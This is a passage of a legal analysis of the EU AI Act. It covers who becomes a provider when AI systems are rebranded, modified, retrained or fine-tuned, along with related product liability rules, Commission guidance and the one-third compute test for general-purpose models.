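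Mishcon de Reya thinks these words have little effect, and that a company that tries to hand its duties back to the original provider by contract remains liable for them under the Act. The staffing firm could still pay the vendor to write the documentation, run the tests and monitor the system, and could demand compensation if the vendor did the work badly. But the authority would send its orders and fines to the staffing firm.

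Companies can already divide work and costs by contract, including after a substantial modification, so this view does not explain why the clause appears only in point (a). The clause also refers to allocating the obligations themselves, not their cost. A more natural reading is that the vendor can agree to keep the provider's duties, in which case the staffing firm only distributes the system.

That reading also has problems. The authority is not a party to the contract and may not know about it, and the vendor may be insolvent by the time something goes wrong. Article 25(2) ends the vendor's status as provider whenever one of the triggers occurs, with no exception for contracts. The text probably favours leaving the duties with the vendor, provided it has clearly accepted them and can perform them. But a staffing firm would be unwise to rely on this before the Commission or a court confirms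 it, because the firm would bear any fine if the reading were wrong.

No contract can leave the system without a provider or release the employers from their duties as deployers.

### A rebranded chatbot that is not high-risk

A logo matters less for the furniture shop's customer-service chatbot, because Article 25 does not apply and, under Article 3(3), a provider must also have developed the system or had it developed. A shop that buys a finished chatbot and changes only the logo has done neither, so it is probably a deployer.

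The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are final but not binding, support this. They describe a typical provider as a company that offers a chatbot to customers under its own name. Those customers may include businesses that build the chatbot into their own processes without modifying it, as the shop does. By contrast, a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies another provider's generative system, for example with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name. The original provider remains responsible for the original system.

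The shop would also be a provider if it had the chatbot built to order. A reseller that offers the chatbot to other shops as its own product is harder to classify. The reseller fits the Commission's description of a typical provider, but it has not developed anything if it only relabels finished software. The Commission does not discuss that case.

A company that does become the provider already owes the Article 50 transparency duties. The European Commission has fairly specific expectations about the notice under Article 50(1), which tells customers that they are dealing with AI:

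- One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough, but complaints handling is likely to need periodic reminders.
- A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant" or a general statement that the website's services use AI.
- The chatbot must disclose what it is if a customer asks.
- The exception for obvious cases does not cover help-desk chatbots whose replies customers may take for human ones.

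Generated text must carry a machine-readable mark, but a company that rebrands someone else's product usually can't build that mark into the model. The Commission encourages model developers to do so, which would help companies further down the supply chain.

Rebranding can also remove a notice that the vendor had built in. For example, the shop's marketing department might replace the chatbot's opening line, "You are chatting with an AI system", with "Hi, I'm Emma" and a photograph of a woman. The Commission mentions a human profile picture as a factor in judging whether the use of AI is obvious. If the shop is the provider, it has breached Article 50(1), but if it is only a deployer, Article 50(1) places no duty on it, and the vendor can answer that the chatbot had a proper notice when supplied. An authority could argue that the new greeting makes the shop a provider, but changing a greeting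 is a much smaller modification than adding new training data. It may be easier to act under EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading commercial practices. A vendor can avoid the problem by making the notice impossible to remove.

### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 law for products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", but the old law continues only for products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

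Software is now expressly a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Under recital 13, providers under the AI Act should be treated as manufacturers. Article 4(10)(b) keeps the rule on names, and recital 36 extends it to a company that authorises someone else to apply its name, as a white-label customer usually does. According to *Suppliers sharing names with producers beware* (2025), a legal commentary, *Ford Italia* is therefore bound to shape how courts read the new provision.

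The AI Act and the Directive attach different consequences to the same logo.

| | Article 25(1)(a) of the AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Products | High-risk AI systems | All products, including software |
| What the brand owner owes | Compliance before and during sale, even if nobody suffers harm | Compensation after a defect has caused harm |
| Who acts against it | Public authorities | The injured person, or an insurer that has paid |
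| Original maker | No longer the provider of that specific system | Remains liable alongside the brand owner |
| Effect of a contract | May allocate the duties, though lawyers dispute how far | None on the injured person's claim |

The Directive also limits liability to death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, and it excludes property used only for work and data used professionally. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss are not enough by themselves. An applicant unfairly rejected by the staffing firm's system will usually have no claim under the Directive and must turn to discrimination or data protection law. The staffing firm therefore has heavy regulatory duties but little exposure to product liability claims. A retailer that sells an AI heating controller under its own brand has few duties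 under the AI Act if the controller is not high-risk, but it is in Philips's position if the controller starts a fire.

A chatbot that gives dangerous advice is harder to classify. If the furniture shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a wardrobe doesn't need fixing to the wall, and the wardrobe falls on a child, the injury is a kind of damage the law covers. However, recital 13 excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. The shop would argue that information caused the injury, while the family would argue that the software malfunctioned. The family seems to have the better case, since the chatbot generated the answer itself, whereas an e-book only stores what its author wrote.

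A brand owner may also struggle to defend itself because the vendor has most of the technical records. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, and must presume a defect if the defendant fails to do so. A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm in question. The brand owner can rebut these presumptions, but it needs the vendor's records to do so.

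A brand owner that lets the vendor update the software also cannot escape liability by proving that an update introduced the defect, because under the Directive a product remains within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer consents to a third party's updates. It can seek reimbursement from the vendor unless it built a small company's software into its own product and waived that right by contract.

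### Companies that modify the product

Article 8(2) of the Directive has a separate rule for modifiers. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety law decides what is substantial. For high-risk AI systems that is presumably the AI Act's own test. If no safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

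- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or raises the level of risk.

The furniture shop would meet neither condition by just putting a new logo on its chatbot, but it would probably meet both if it connected the chatbot to customers' smart locks so that delivery drivers could get in.

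The modified product counts as a new one, and a new ten-year limit on claims starts. But a modifier is not liable if it proves that the defect lies in a part that its modification did not affect. Companies that have put their name on the product have no such defence. A company that rebuilds half of a system without branding it may therefore be liable for less than one that only adds a logo. This makes sense only if liability is based on the buyer's trust, not on the company's control over the product.

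### Reliance and control

Employers know and rely on the staffing firm's name and will turn to the firm when something goes wrong, which is a good reason to hold it responsible. It would be unsatisfactory if the firm could charge for its reputation and then refer them to a vendor they had never heard of.

But putting its logo on the product gives the staffing firm no technical control. The firm can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, and it may not know when the vendor changes something. The CJEU could set this objection aside in *Fennia* because Saeco, which had built the machine, remained liable as well. Under Article 25 the vendor stops being the provider, and buyers' reliance on the staffing firm does not explain why the vendor should. A rule that made both companies providers would fit the reasoning in *Fennia* better.

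Defenders of the rule can reply that a brand owner has a different kind of control, because it chooses the vendor and can test the system on sample CVs before launch. It can also insist on documentation and advance notice of updates, and refuse to put its name on the product if the vendor won't agree. Mishcon de Reya recommends such contractual safeguards, along with internal procedures to ensure that a company brands only systems that are clearly not high-risk.

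The value of this reply depends on bargaining power. A supermarket chain that commissions software from a small developer can demand almost anything. A staffing firm with 30 employees will probably have to accept a large vendor's standard terms, and its only real choice is whether to use its own name. If it sells the same system under the vendor's name instead, it can be a distributor, with lighter duties. Using both names is risky, because Article 25(1)(a) does not require the vendor's name to be removed, and the Saeco logo on the coffee machine did not protect Philips.

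## Retraining and extending a hiring system already in use

Article 25(1)(b) applies to customers who change a system that is already high-risk. CERRE illustrates it with a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor has carried out a conformity assessment for one purpose, ranking candidates against a defined competency profile for entry-level shop jobs. Some time later the retailer's HR department makes three changes:

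- It reconfigures the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion as well.
- It feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, on which the vendor neither trained nor validated the model.
- It adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings and recommends whether they fit the job.

CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor did not anticipate the changes in its first assessment. A retailer that does all this after 2 December 2027 will then be the provider of the changed system. Smaller changes are harder to judge, but the same wording in Article 3(23) applies to them.

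### The three changes under Article 3(23)

The system is already in use, so the timing condition is met. The vendor assessed it for outside applicants to entry-level jobs, so on these facts it did not foresee promotions, attendance data or video. The remaining condition is met if the changes either modify the purpose that the vendor assessed or affect the system's compliance with the technical requirements.

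Using the system for promotions changes its purpose. Annex III lists recruitment in point 4(a) and decisions on promotion, dismissal and performance in point 4(b). CERRE thinks a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial. The retailer could not defend itself by proving that the system ranks employees as accurately as applicants.

The attendance data probably affect compliance. Article 10 requires relevant and sufficiently representative training and test data, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. An attendance record may mix lateness with sick leave, and a model trained on job applications has never had to tell them apart. Nobody has measured how often it marks down employees with a chronic illness. The video feature is a new function with its own sources of error, such as accents and poor lighting. (If it infers emotions, the retailer may have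 a more immediate problem, because Article 5 already bans most emotion inference in the workplace.)

It is less clear how much a change must do to "affect" compliance. A change probably affects compliance when the vendor's old evidence no longer shows that the system complies. "Affect" can't refer only to changes that make the system unlawful, since a new assessment would then just confirm the breach. CERRE takes a similar view and includes changes that make the system meet the requirements to a different degree, so on its reading an improvement can count too.

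Recital 128 of the EU AI Act calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance. This is a lower threshold than Article 3(23), which requires that compliance *is* affected. The article prevails because a recital can only help to interpret it. The recital gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. Taken literally, these would make a vendor reassess its product whenever it upgraded its servers, so they make more sense if they refer to changes deep enough to cast doubt on the old test results.

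The retailer needs a new conformity assessment even if it never supplies the modified system to anyone else, because the European Commission's *Article 43* also covers systems that the current deployer continues to use. For hiring systems, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body, so the retailer would have to certify software it mostly did not write.

The whole system counts as new, including the ranking of outside applicants, which the retailer did not change. Under the Product Liability Directive, by contrast, a company that modifies a product is not liable for defects in parts that its change did not affect. The retailer could try to limit its role by building the video analysis as a separate tool. It would then be the provider of that tool, while the vendor remained responsible for the ranking. This separation would be hard to defend if recruiters combined the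 two scores, given the Commission's draft view that systems that jointly influence a decision are a single system.

### Why the first assessment matters so much

A change that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial conformity assessment is not substantial under Article 3(23). Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn in use, and to its performance, are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that these changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

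Articles 3(23) and 43(4) overlap only partly. Recital 128 describes learning as *automatic* adaptation, so a model that staff retrain once a year may not qualify under Article 43(4). Its provider could still rely on the general wording of Article 3(23). It would be odd if Article 3(23) set looser terms for changing these systems than Article 43(4) sets for systems that learn automatically, so a careful vendor would document planned changes in the same detail for both kinds of system.

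The exemption for foreseen changes makes sense only for changes that the vendor has assessed and accepted. Article 9 requires a provider to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the vendor's risk file may well warn that customers might use the system for promotions. The exemption should not cover that use, even though the vendor literally foresaw it.

The vendor can therefore influence who will need a new assessment years later. CERRE calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice, because it determines how the burden of reassessment falls along the supply chain. For the retailer's system, the options look like this:

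| | Narrow first assessment | Broad first assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Entry-level shop jobs, outside applicants | All the retailer's vacancies, and promotions |
| Planned changes | None | Yearly retraining and model replacement, within stated limits |
| Vendor's work before sale | Test one use | Test every use and show how the system stays compliant after each planned change |
| Customer who later extends the system | Easily becomes the provider | Often remains a deployer |

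A broad assessment is usually better for the people the system ranks, because the vendor tests the extensions before anyone uses them. It is also expensive, and the vendor has to recover the cost from all its customers, including those who only hire shop assistants. A narrow assessment keeps the price down and is honest if the vendor says clearly what it covers. Problems arise when the vendor's salespeople encourage uses that its engineers left out of the assessment. Since the system's intended purpose includes the uses described in sales material, a customer could argue that the vendor had already extended the purpose and should have assessed those uses.

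Vendors might also be tempted to define the baseline broadly by writing, for example, that "the customer may retrain and extend the system". In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) use the word "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of the Act but defeats its purpose. Such a blanket permission would fit that description. They argue that high compliance costs encourage companies to defeat the Act's purpose, while heavy fines encourage them to stay formally within the law. The permission should still fail legally, because Article 43(4) and Annex IV call for a detailed description of the changes and of the measures that keep the system compliant. But no outside body checks a hiring system's assessment in advance, so an authority might discover the problem only after a complaint.

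Article 13 requires the vendor's instructions for use to list any changes determined in advance, so the retailer can look them up. A customer can ask for the list before it buys.

Some systems from before December 2027 will have no baseline, because they are exempt until their design changes significantly. Recital 39 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this exemption to every later unit of the same type and model. A retailer could therefore buy a hiring system in 2029 that nobody has assessed, because the vendor sold its first copy in 2027. If the retailer then changed the system, there would be no list of foreseen changes, so whether the change was significant would have to depend on the purpose and the risk alone.

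### Four smaller changes

CERRE varies the retailer's case so that only one thing changes at a time. It leaves all four variants open.

**More job roles.** The retailer extends the system from entry-level jobs to every vacancy, but still uses it only for outside applicants and adds no data or features. The system still ranks applicants, so its use falls under the same item in Annex III. The retailer can also argue that it has not changed the system. Article 3(23) requires a change to the system itself, not just to the applications it processes.

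However, Article 3(23) refers to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, which was hiring for entry-level shop jobs. A ranking that works for cashiers may be useless for accountants, whose CVs contain different qualifications and career paths. If the retailer has to enter new competency profiles to make the system work, it has arguably changed the system as well.

It is unsettled whether purposes should be compared by Annex III category or by the vendor's own description. The text supports using the vendor's description, though a small change, such as from hiring cashiers to hiring shelf-stackers, is very unlikely to count as a modification. Showing that it has not modified the system would not help the retailer much, because it would then be a deployer that ignores the instructions for use, and the maximum fine is the same.

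Every year the HR department retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The kind of data and the purpose stay the same. Safety is a good reason to allow this, because a model that is never retrained gets worse as jobs and CVs change. If each retraining required a full assessment, many employers would keep the old model.

Retraining may change how accurate the system is for different demographic groups, and CERRE gives a similar effect as an example of a change that affects compliance. The retailer's data may also record whom its recruiters chose. If they favoured applicants from certain schools last year, the retrained model may learn to do so more consistently.

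A vendor can plan in advance to retrain a model, and on what data, but it cannot know what the model will learn. Because Article 43(4) refers to changes in performance as well as in the system, the plan probably also needs limits on the result, such as a maximum gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women, and a test after each round of retraining. Retraining that passes the test would then be routine. Without such limits, the retailer runs a considerable risk of becoming the system's legal provider.

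**New scoring weights.** The retailer's HR department uses the vendor's settings page to change the ranking weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. Here the retailer has its strongest argument that it has not become the provider, because the vendor built the settings for customers and must have foreseen their use. If using them made a customer the provider, buying configurable software would be legally risky.

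However, a vendor can foresee that customers will move a slider without having tested every position. Suppose the vendor's default gives 20 of 100 points to uninterrupted work experience, and the retailer raises that to 60. No code has changed, but people who took time off to raise children now rank lower. Lowering the cut-off seems less harmful, since more applicants get through, but recruiters with a longer shortlist may rely more on its order.

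Nobody has decided whether "foreseen" covers the full range of a setting or only the part that the vendor tested. The full range seems right where the instructions present it as safe to use, because the vendor can lock extreme values or warn against them, while a customer cannot tell from a settings page which values were tested. If the system discriminates at untested values, the fault lies in the vendor's assessment. A customer that ignores a clear warning is in a weaker position.

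**A new underlying model.** The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer version, and predictive accuracy changes significantly. The vendor is already the provider, so the retailer's role does not change. The dispute is about whether the vendor must repeat its conformity assessment. (The amount of computation used to train or modify the model, which matters for the separate rules on general-purpose models, does not decide this.)

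Replacing the model is a strong reason to require a new assessment, because the new model can have new weaknesses even if it is better on average, and much of the vendor's old test evidence is about the previous model. The vendor would reply that it planned for model replacement from the start and runs the same acceptance tests on each version. It might add that the model's developer is about to withdraw the old version.

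The Commission will have to say whether a vendor can foresee a model that did not exist when the vendor made its assessment. Acceptance tests might be enough if they cover accuracy, robustness and differences between groups, and if the vendor would reject a model that failed. A statement that "the underlying model may change" should not be enough.

The vendor may want to try the new model on a random 5% of applications first, a common practice known as A/B testing. CERRE points out that this could count either as research on a new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such testing for high-risk systems, but requires, among other things, a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people concerned. It applies only before a system is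 on the market, so a vendor that relies on it for an update seems to accept that the updated version is a new system, which it would normally want to deny.

### A hospital where nobody changed the failing system

The definition works system by system, and CERRE's hospital example exposes a gap in that approach. A hospital uses four high-risk systems from four vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications before surgery.
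- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation, and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward and warns staff if they deteriorate. It uses tighter alarm thresholds for patients with a high score from A, and looser ones for the rest to avoid needless alarms.
- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of C's output.

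The vendor of A recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C now receive scores distributed differently from those their vendors used to validate them, and C may perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

A more accurate score could do harm. For example, the old version of A might have overestimated an 80-year-old patient's risk at 8%, which put her in the high-risk class. The new version correctly gives 4%, which moves her to the low-risk class. C's vendor tuned its thresholds with the old scores, so she had been monitored more closely because of the overestimate. Now C sounds the alarm later, and D may treat her as ready to leave.

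Each vendor can say that it followed the rules, since A's update was within its plan and the other vendors changed nothing. The hospital only installed an update. One answer would be to treat the four systems as a single system that the hospital assembled and put into service. The Commission's draft classification guidelines suggest this approach. The update to A would then be a change to the combined system, and nobody assessed that combination in advance. But the Commission wrote the draft to decide whether a system is high-risk, not who has modified it. Applying it here would also make the hospital the provider of four products whose models it cannot inspect.

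CERRE does not choose a solution, but it refers to the rules on supply agreements and on monitoring after sale. Under Article 72, a provider's monitoring must, where relevant, include an analysis of how its system interacts with other AI systems. If the vendor of A knows that other products use its score, it therefore has some responsibility to monitor those interactions, but it does not have to hold back an update until the other vendors have checked their thresholds. A hospital would do better to run the new version of A silently beside the old one for a few weeks and count how many patients change class.

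### How older product rules handle changes

Recital 128 describes substantial modification as a commonly established notion in EU product law. The main general source for it is the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding 2022 handbook on product rules. According to CERRE, the guide has three criteria for treating a modified product as new. The first is an unforeseen change in performance, purpose or type, and the second is a changed hazard or a higher risk. These two closely match the Product Liability Directive's fallback test. The third criterion is that someone makes the product available, or puts it into service where the relevant law covers that.

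The AI Act is stricter than the Blue Guide about new purposes. Under the Blue Guide, a new purpose matters only if the hazard changes or the risk rises, but under Article 3(23) of the Act, a new purpose is enough by itself to make a modification substantial. The Blue Guide also treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, and it does not require companies to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. If the same applies under the AI Act, a vendor that swaps one component could reuse much of its old file, but the retailer could do so only if it had the vendor's file.

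Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation resembles Article 25 of the AI Act even more closely. It transfers the manufacturer's duties to a company that sells a device under its own name, changes the intended purpose, or modifies the device so that compliance "may be affected". Recital 128 of the AI Act uses nearly the same words, and the EU legislator could have used them in Article 3(23) if it had wanted such a low threshold. Article 16 is also clearer on rebranding. It lets a distributor or importer agree with the manufacturer that the manufacturer keeps the duties, provided that the label identifies the manufacturer. The AI Act has no comparable explanation of the vague reference to contracts in Article 25(1)(a).

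For practical detail, CERRE recommends MDCG 2020-3, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national experts. It includes a decision flowchart and examples of significant and non-significant software changes. But it covers older devices that lose their transitional protection after a significant change, not customers who become manufacturers under Article 16. It is therefore more relevant to the AI Act's exemption for older systems than to Article 25, though its format would suit both.

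The most recent model is the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Like the AI Act, it defines a substantial modification as a change that affects compliance or alters the product's intended purpose, but its definition does not mention whether the manufacturer foresaw the change. The Commission has addressed that point in guidance. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the Commission released a draft of the guidance on 3 March 2026 and adopted the final version on 27 July.

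CERRE, writing before the final version, reports that the draft treats an update as substantial rather than routine if it brings new or increased risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. The factors include new ways to attack the product and changes in the likelihood or impact of known risks. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, another law firm's summary of the draft, adds that the party "making or commissioning" a substantial change becomes the manufacturer. A similar rule for AI would settle who is responsible if the retailer hires consultants to build its video feature.

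The European Commission's final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act has flowcharts and 67 practical examples, according to *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The guidance is not binding. The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for hiring systems. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, had worried that ordinary security fixes would set off heavy compliance work. In *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* (2026), it welcomes revisions that reduce this risk.

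Retraining that only reduces a known bias would be the AI equivalent of a security fix. It changes how well the system meets the requirements, so it might need a new assessment on CERRE's reading of "affected". An exemption would be sensible for changes that demonstrably lower the risk and keep the system's purpose the same. The exemption would have to require tests on all the relevant groups, because reducing one group's error rate can raise another's.

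| Rule | Is a new purpose enough by itself? | What if the purpose stays the same? | Does it matter that the maker foresaw the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 3(23) | Yes | Compliance is affected | Yes |
| Blue Guide | No, the hazard or risk must also change | Performance or type changes, and so does the hazard or risk | Yes |
| Medical Device Regulation, Article 16 | Yes | Compliance may be affected | Not mentioned |
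| Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Compliance is affected | Only in the guidance |

The European Union's 2026 amendments took machinery out of most of the AI Act, including Article 25, so changes to AI in machinery fall under the Machinery Regulation instead. That regulation applies from January 2027 and has its own definition of substantial modification, which CERRE describes as similar to the Blue Guide's.

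### Guidance, and small changes that add up

CERRE wants the AI Office to explain when a change affects compliance, using three kinds of material. It proposes general criteria, such as new functions that raise the risk or significant changes in accuracy, bias, robustness or interpretability, with numerical thresholds where feasible. It also proposes a catalogue of the places where changes occur:

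- the model, for example through fine-tuning or a new type of input;
- the surrounding system, for example through new tools, data sources or standing instructions to the model;
- the safeguards, such as filters and safety thresholds;
- the organisation, for example if a company changes who oversees the system or monitors it after sale.

Finally, it recommends lists of changes that do and do not count, written for engineers as much as for lawyers. The lists would probably help most, since an HR manager changing the system's settings needs an example rather than a criterion. The last item in the catalogue, human oversight, is easy to overlook because it can change without anyone touching the software, as when a retailer cuts the number of recruiters who review rejected applicants from six to one.

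The think tank CERRE says in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a summary of its work, that duties should follow meaningful changes in risk and not minor technical adjustments, so routine updates should generally stay outside the rules. This creates a loophole, because a company could transform a system through many updates that are each too small to count. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodically reviewing whether a series of small changes has together become a substantial modification.

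In a hypothetical example, the retailer's system shortlists 30% of men and 28% of women at the first assessment, and the vendor has documented a maximum gap of four percentage points. Each yearly retraining widens the gap by one point. Every change looks trivial compared with the previous year's version, but the gap exceeds the documented maximum after the third retraining, when it reaches five points, and grows to seven after the fifth.

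The present wording may already cover this. Article 3(23) measures a change against the *initial* assessment, so the third retraining exceeds what the vendor planned, however small the step. A company could reply that the definition refers to "a change", and that the third retraining changed the system no more than the first two did. That reply is weak if the vendor has documented a limit. Without one, no single retraining stands out, and only a periodic review would reliably catch the cumulative change.

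The objection to a review is its cost, which CERRE says the AI Office should weigh. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. Those figures cover compliance as a whole, and a review would cost much less, but a vendor with 500 customers who each retrain their own copy would have 500 versions to check. Companies might respond by updating less often, which would leave known faults unfixed for longer. Reviews could also turn into paperwork if nobody acts on the results.

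Much of the evidence for a review should already exist, because providers must manage risks continuously and monitor their systems after sale. A review could therefore consist largely of comparing the latest results with those in the first assessment, and it could be limited to systems that have changed since the last review. CERRE has not proposed how often reviews should happen or who should carry them out, and those choices would largely determine the cost.

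Apple and Booking.com, both CERRE members, gave support or input to the series, as did Microsoft, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for its contents. Companies that update software constantly would benefit from a high threshold, so the advice to leave routine changes alone calls for some caution. The periodic review would give the same companies more work, so sponsorship is unlikely to explain that proposal.

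## Fine-tuning a general-purpose model

The furniture shop's engineers trained their chatbot's underlying model further on old customer emails. Article 25 does not govern that change, because it covers AI systems and not the models inside them. Recital 97 of the Act notes that developers can fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models", but the Act never says when a company that does this becomes the new model's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, explain when it does. They are not binding, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it will base its enforcement on them.

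### The one-third test

The Commission considers a downstream modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *Systemic risk* is the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to that class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), and the Commission can also designate models.

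Since "significant" is hard to measure, the Commission uses compute as an indicator. A modifier normally counts as a provider if it used more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model. Often it will not know that figure. If the original developer has not disclosed it and the modifier cannot estimate it, a fixed line applies instead:

- For a model with systemic risk, the line is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.
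- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The Commission normally treats a model that generates language as general-purpose once its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP.

The consultation draft set the threshold for a general-purpose model at about 10²² FLOP, according to the comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised it tenfold because the smaller models it had used as examples came from universities and research nonprofits, which it considered unrepresentative.

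The fixed thresholds are almost always stricter than the test based on the original model's actual training compute. A model is usually general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, so a third of its actual compute is usually more than a third of 10²³. The same is true of most systemic-risk models, with 10²⁵ FLOP in place of 10²³. A company modifying a model therefore benefits from finding out the true figure, and an original developer that keeps it secret leaves its largest customers with the stricter threshold.

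These figures may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a news summary from February, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In April the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10²⁵ threshold, which tens of models would soon pass, but that it had not committed to doing so. Changing that threshold would also change the higher fixed line, which the guidelines define as a third of the threshold in force at the time. The Commission appears to have published no revision of the one-third test itself by early December 2026.

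### The shop's emails, counted in FLOP

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Language models process text in word fragments called tokens. Suppose the shop has 100,000 old emails of about 300 tokens each, or 30 million tokens, and trains a model with 70 billion parameters on them once. This takes 6 × 70 billion × 30 million, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is roughly 1/2,600 of the lower fixed line. To reach the line, the shop would need about 80 billion tokens, or more than 260 million emails.

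The Commission also allows companies to calculate training compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of its examples uses chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. Eight such chips would finish the shop's training in under an hour but would need more than three months to reach the lower fixed threshold.

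Under the first formula, if a company retrains all of a model's parameters, the parameter count is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the one-third test compares only the numbers of tokens. If the 70-billion-parameter model was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. If the company cannot find out or estimate how many tokens the original training used, the threshold is 80 billion, about 63 times lower.

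Several details of the count matter to a company that is anywhere near the line:

- Tokens count each time the model trains on them. Three passes over the emails make 90 million tokens.
- An estimate may be off by up to 30%, but the company must document its method and assumptions.
- For a model without systemic risk, only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters counts. For a systemic-risk model, the company must also include, for example, the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even data that it later discarded.
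- Compute used to train a "parent" model does not count when a company trains a smaller model to imitate it, a technique known as distillation.

The last exclusion is generous, because imitating a strong model is a cheap way to acquire some of its abilities.

The guidelines leave open how to treat repeated modifications. For example, a company might use a fifth of the original model's training compute in spring and another fifth in autumn, which together exceed the one-third threshold. Adding the rounds together seems right, since the model that customers receive in autumn reflects both. Otherwise a company could stay below the threshold indefinitely by splitting its training into smaller rounds.

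### What the new provider owes

Recital 109 limits the duties of a company that modifies a model to the modification. A company above the threshold documents what it changed and which data it added, and the original developer documents the rest. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both companies may therefore have duties at once. Under Article 25, by contrast, the original provider of a high-risk system stops being its provider.

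| Subject | Modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model | Modifier of a systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for the AI Office, and information for companies that build on the model | Cover the modification | Cover the modification |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Cover the data used in the modification | Cover the data used in the modification |
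| Representative in the EU | Required if the company is based elsewhere | Required if the company is based elsewhere |
| Notice to the Commission | None | Within two weeks of meeting the line, or of learning that the model will meet it |
| Safety work | None | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Incidents and security | None | Report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure |

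Companies that release a model without systemic risk under a genuine open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. This exemption does not cover the extra duties for systemic-risk models.

If a company modifies a systemic-risk model enough to become the provider of the modified version, the European Commission presumes that this version has systemic risk too. The company can argue in its notification that the model is not among the most capable, but it cannot rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add. The Commission explicitly limits a modifier's obligations to the modification only for documentation and copyright. A modifier might still invoke recital 109, which refers to providers' obligations in general, to argue for the same limit on its systemic-risk obligations. In practice, though, it would have to test the whole model. It can document its own training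 data without help, but it cannot sensibly evaluate only its own contribution to a model's ability to assist with, say, a cyberattack.

A company that keeps its modified model in-house may still have these duties. The Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies can't assume a model they never release is outside the Act.

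These duties already apply, and the Commission has begun to enforce them. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to fine them.

### A modification far above the line

When the Commission drafted the test, it expected few modifiers to meet it. Writing about the draft, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the AI Office assumed no existing modification would bring a company under the rules for systemic-risk models. Eight months after the final guidelines, a coding model called Composer 2 showed that a commercial product could reach the one-third threshold, at least.

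Composer 2 is a model from Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, it was built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor first trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large collection of data, mostly computer code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and training reinforces the behavior that led to good solutions.

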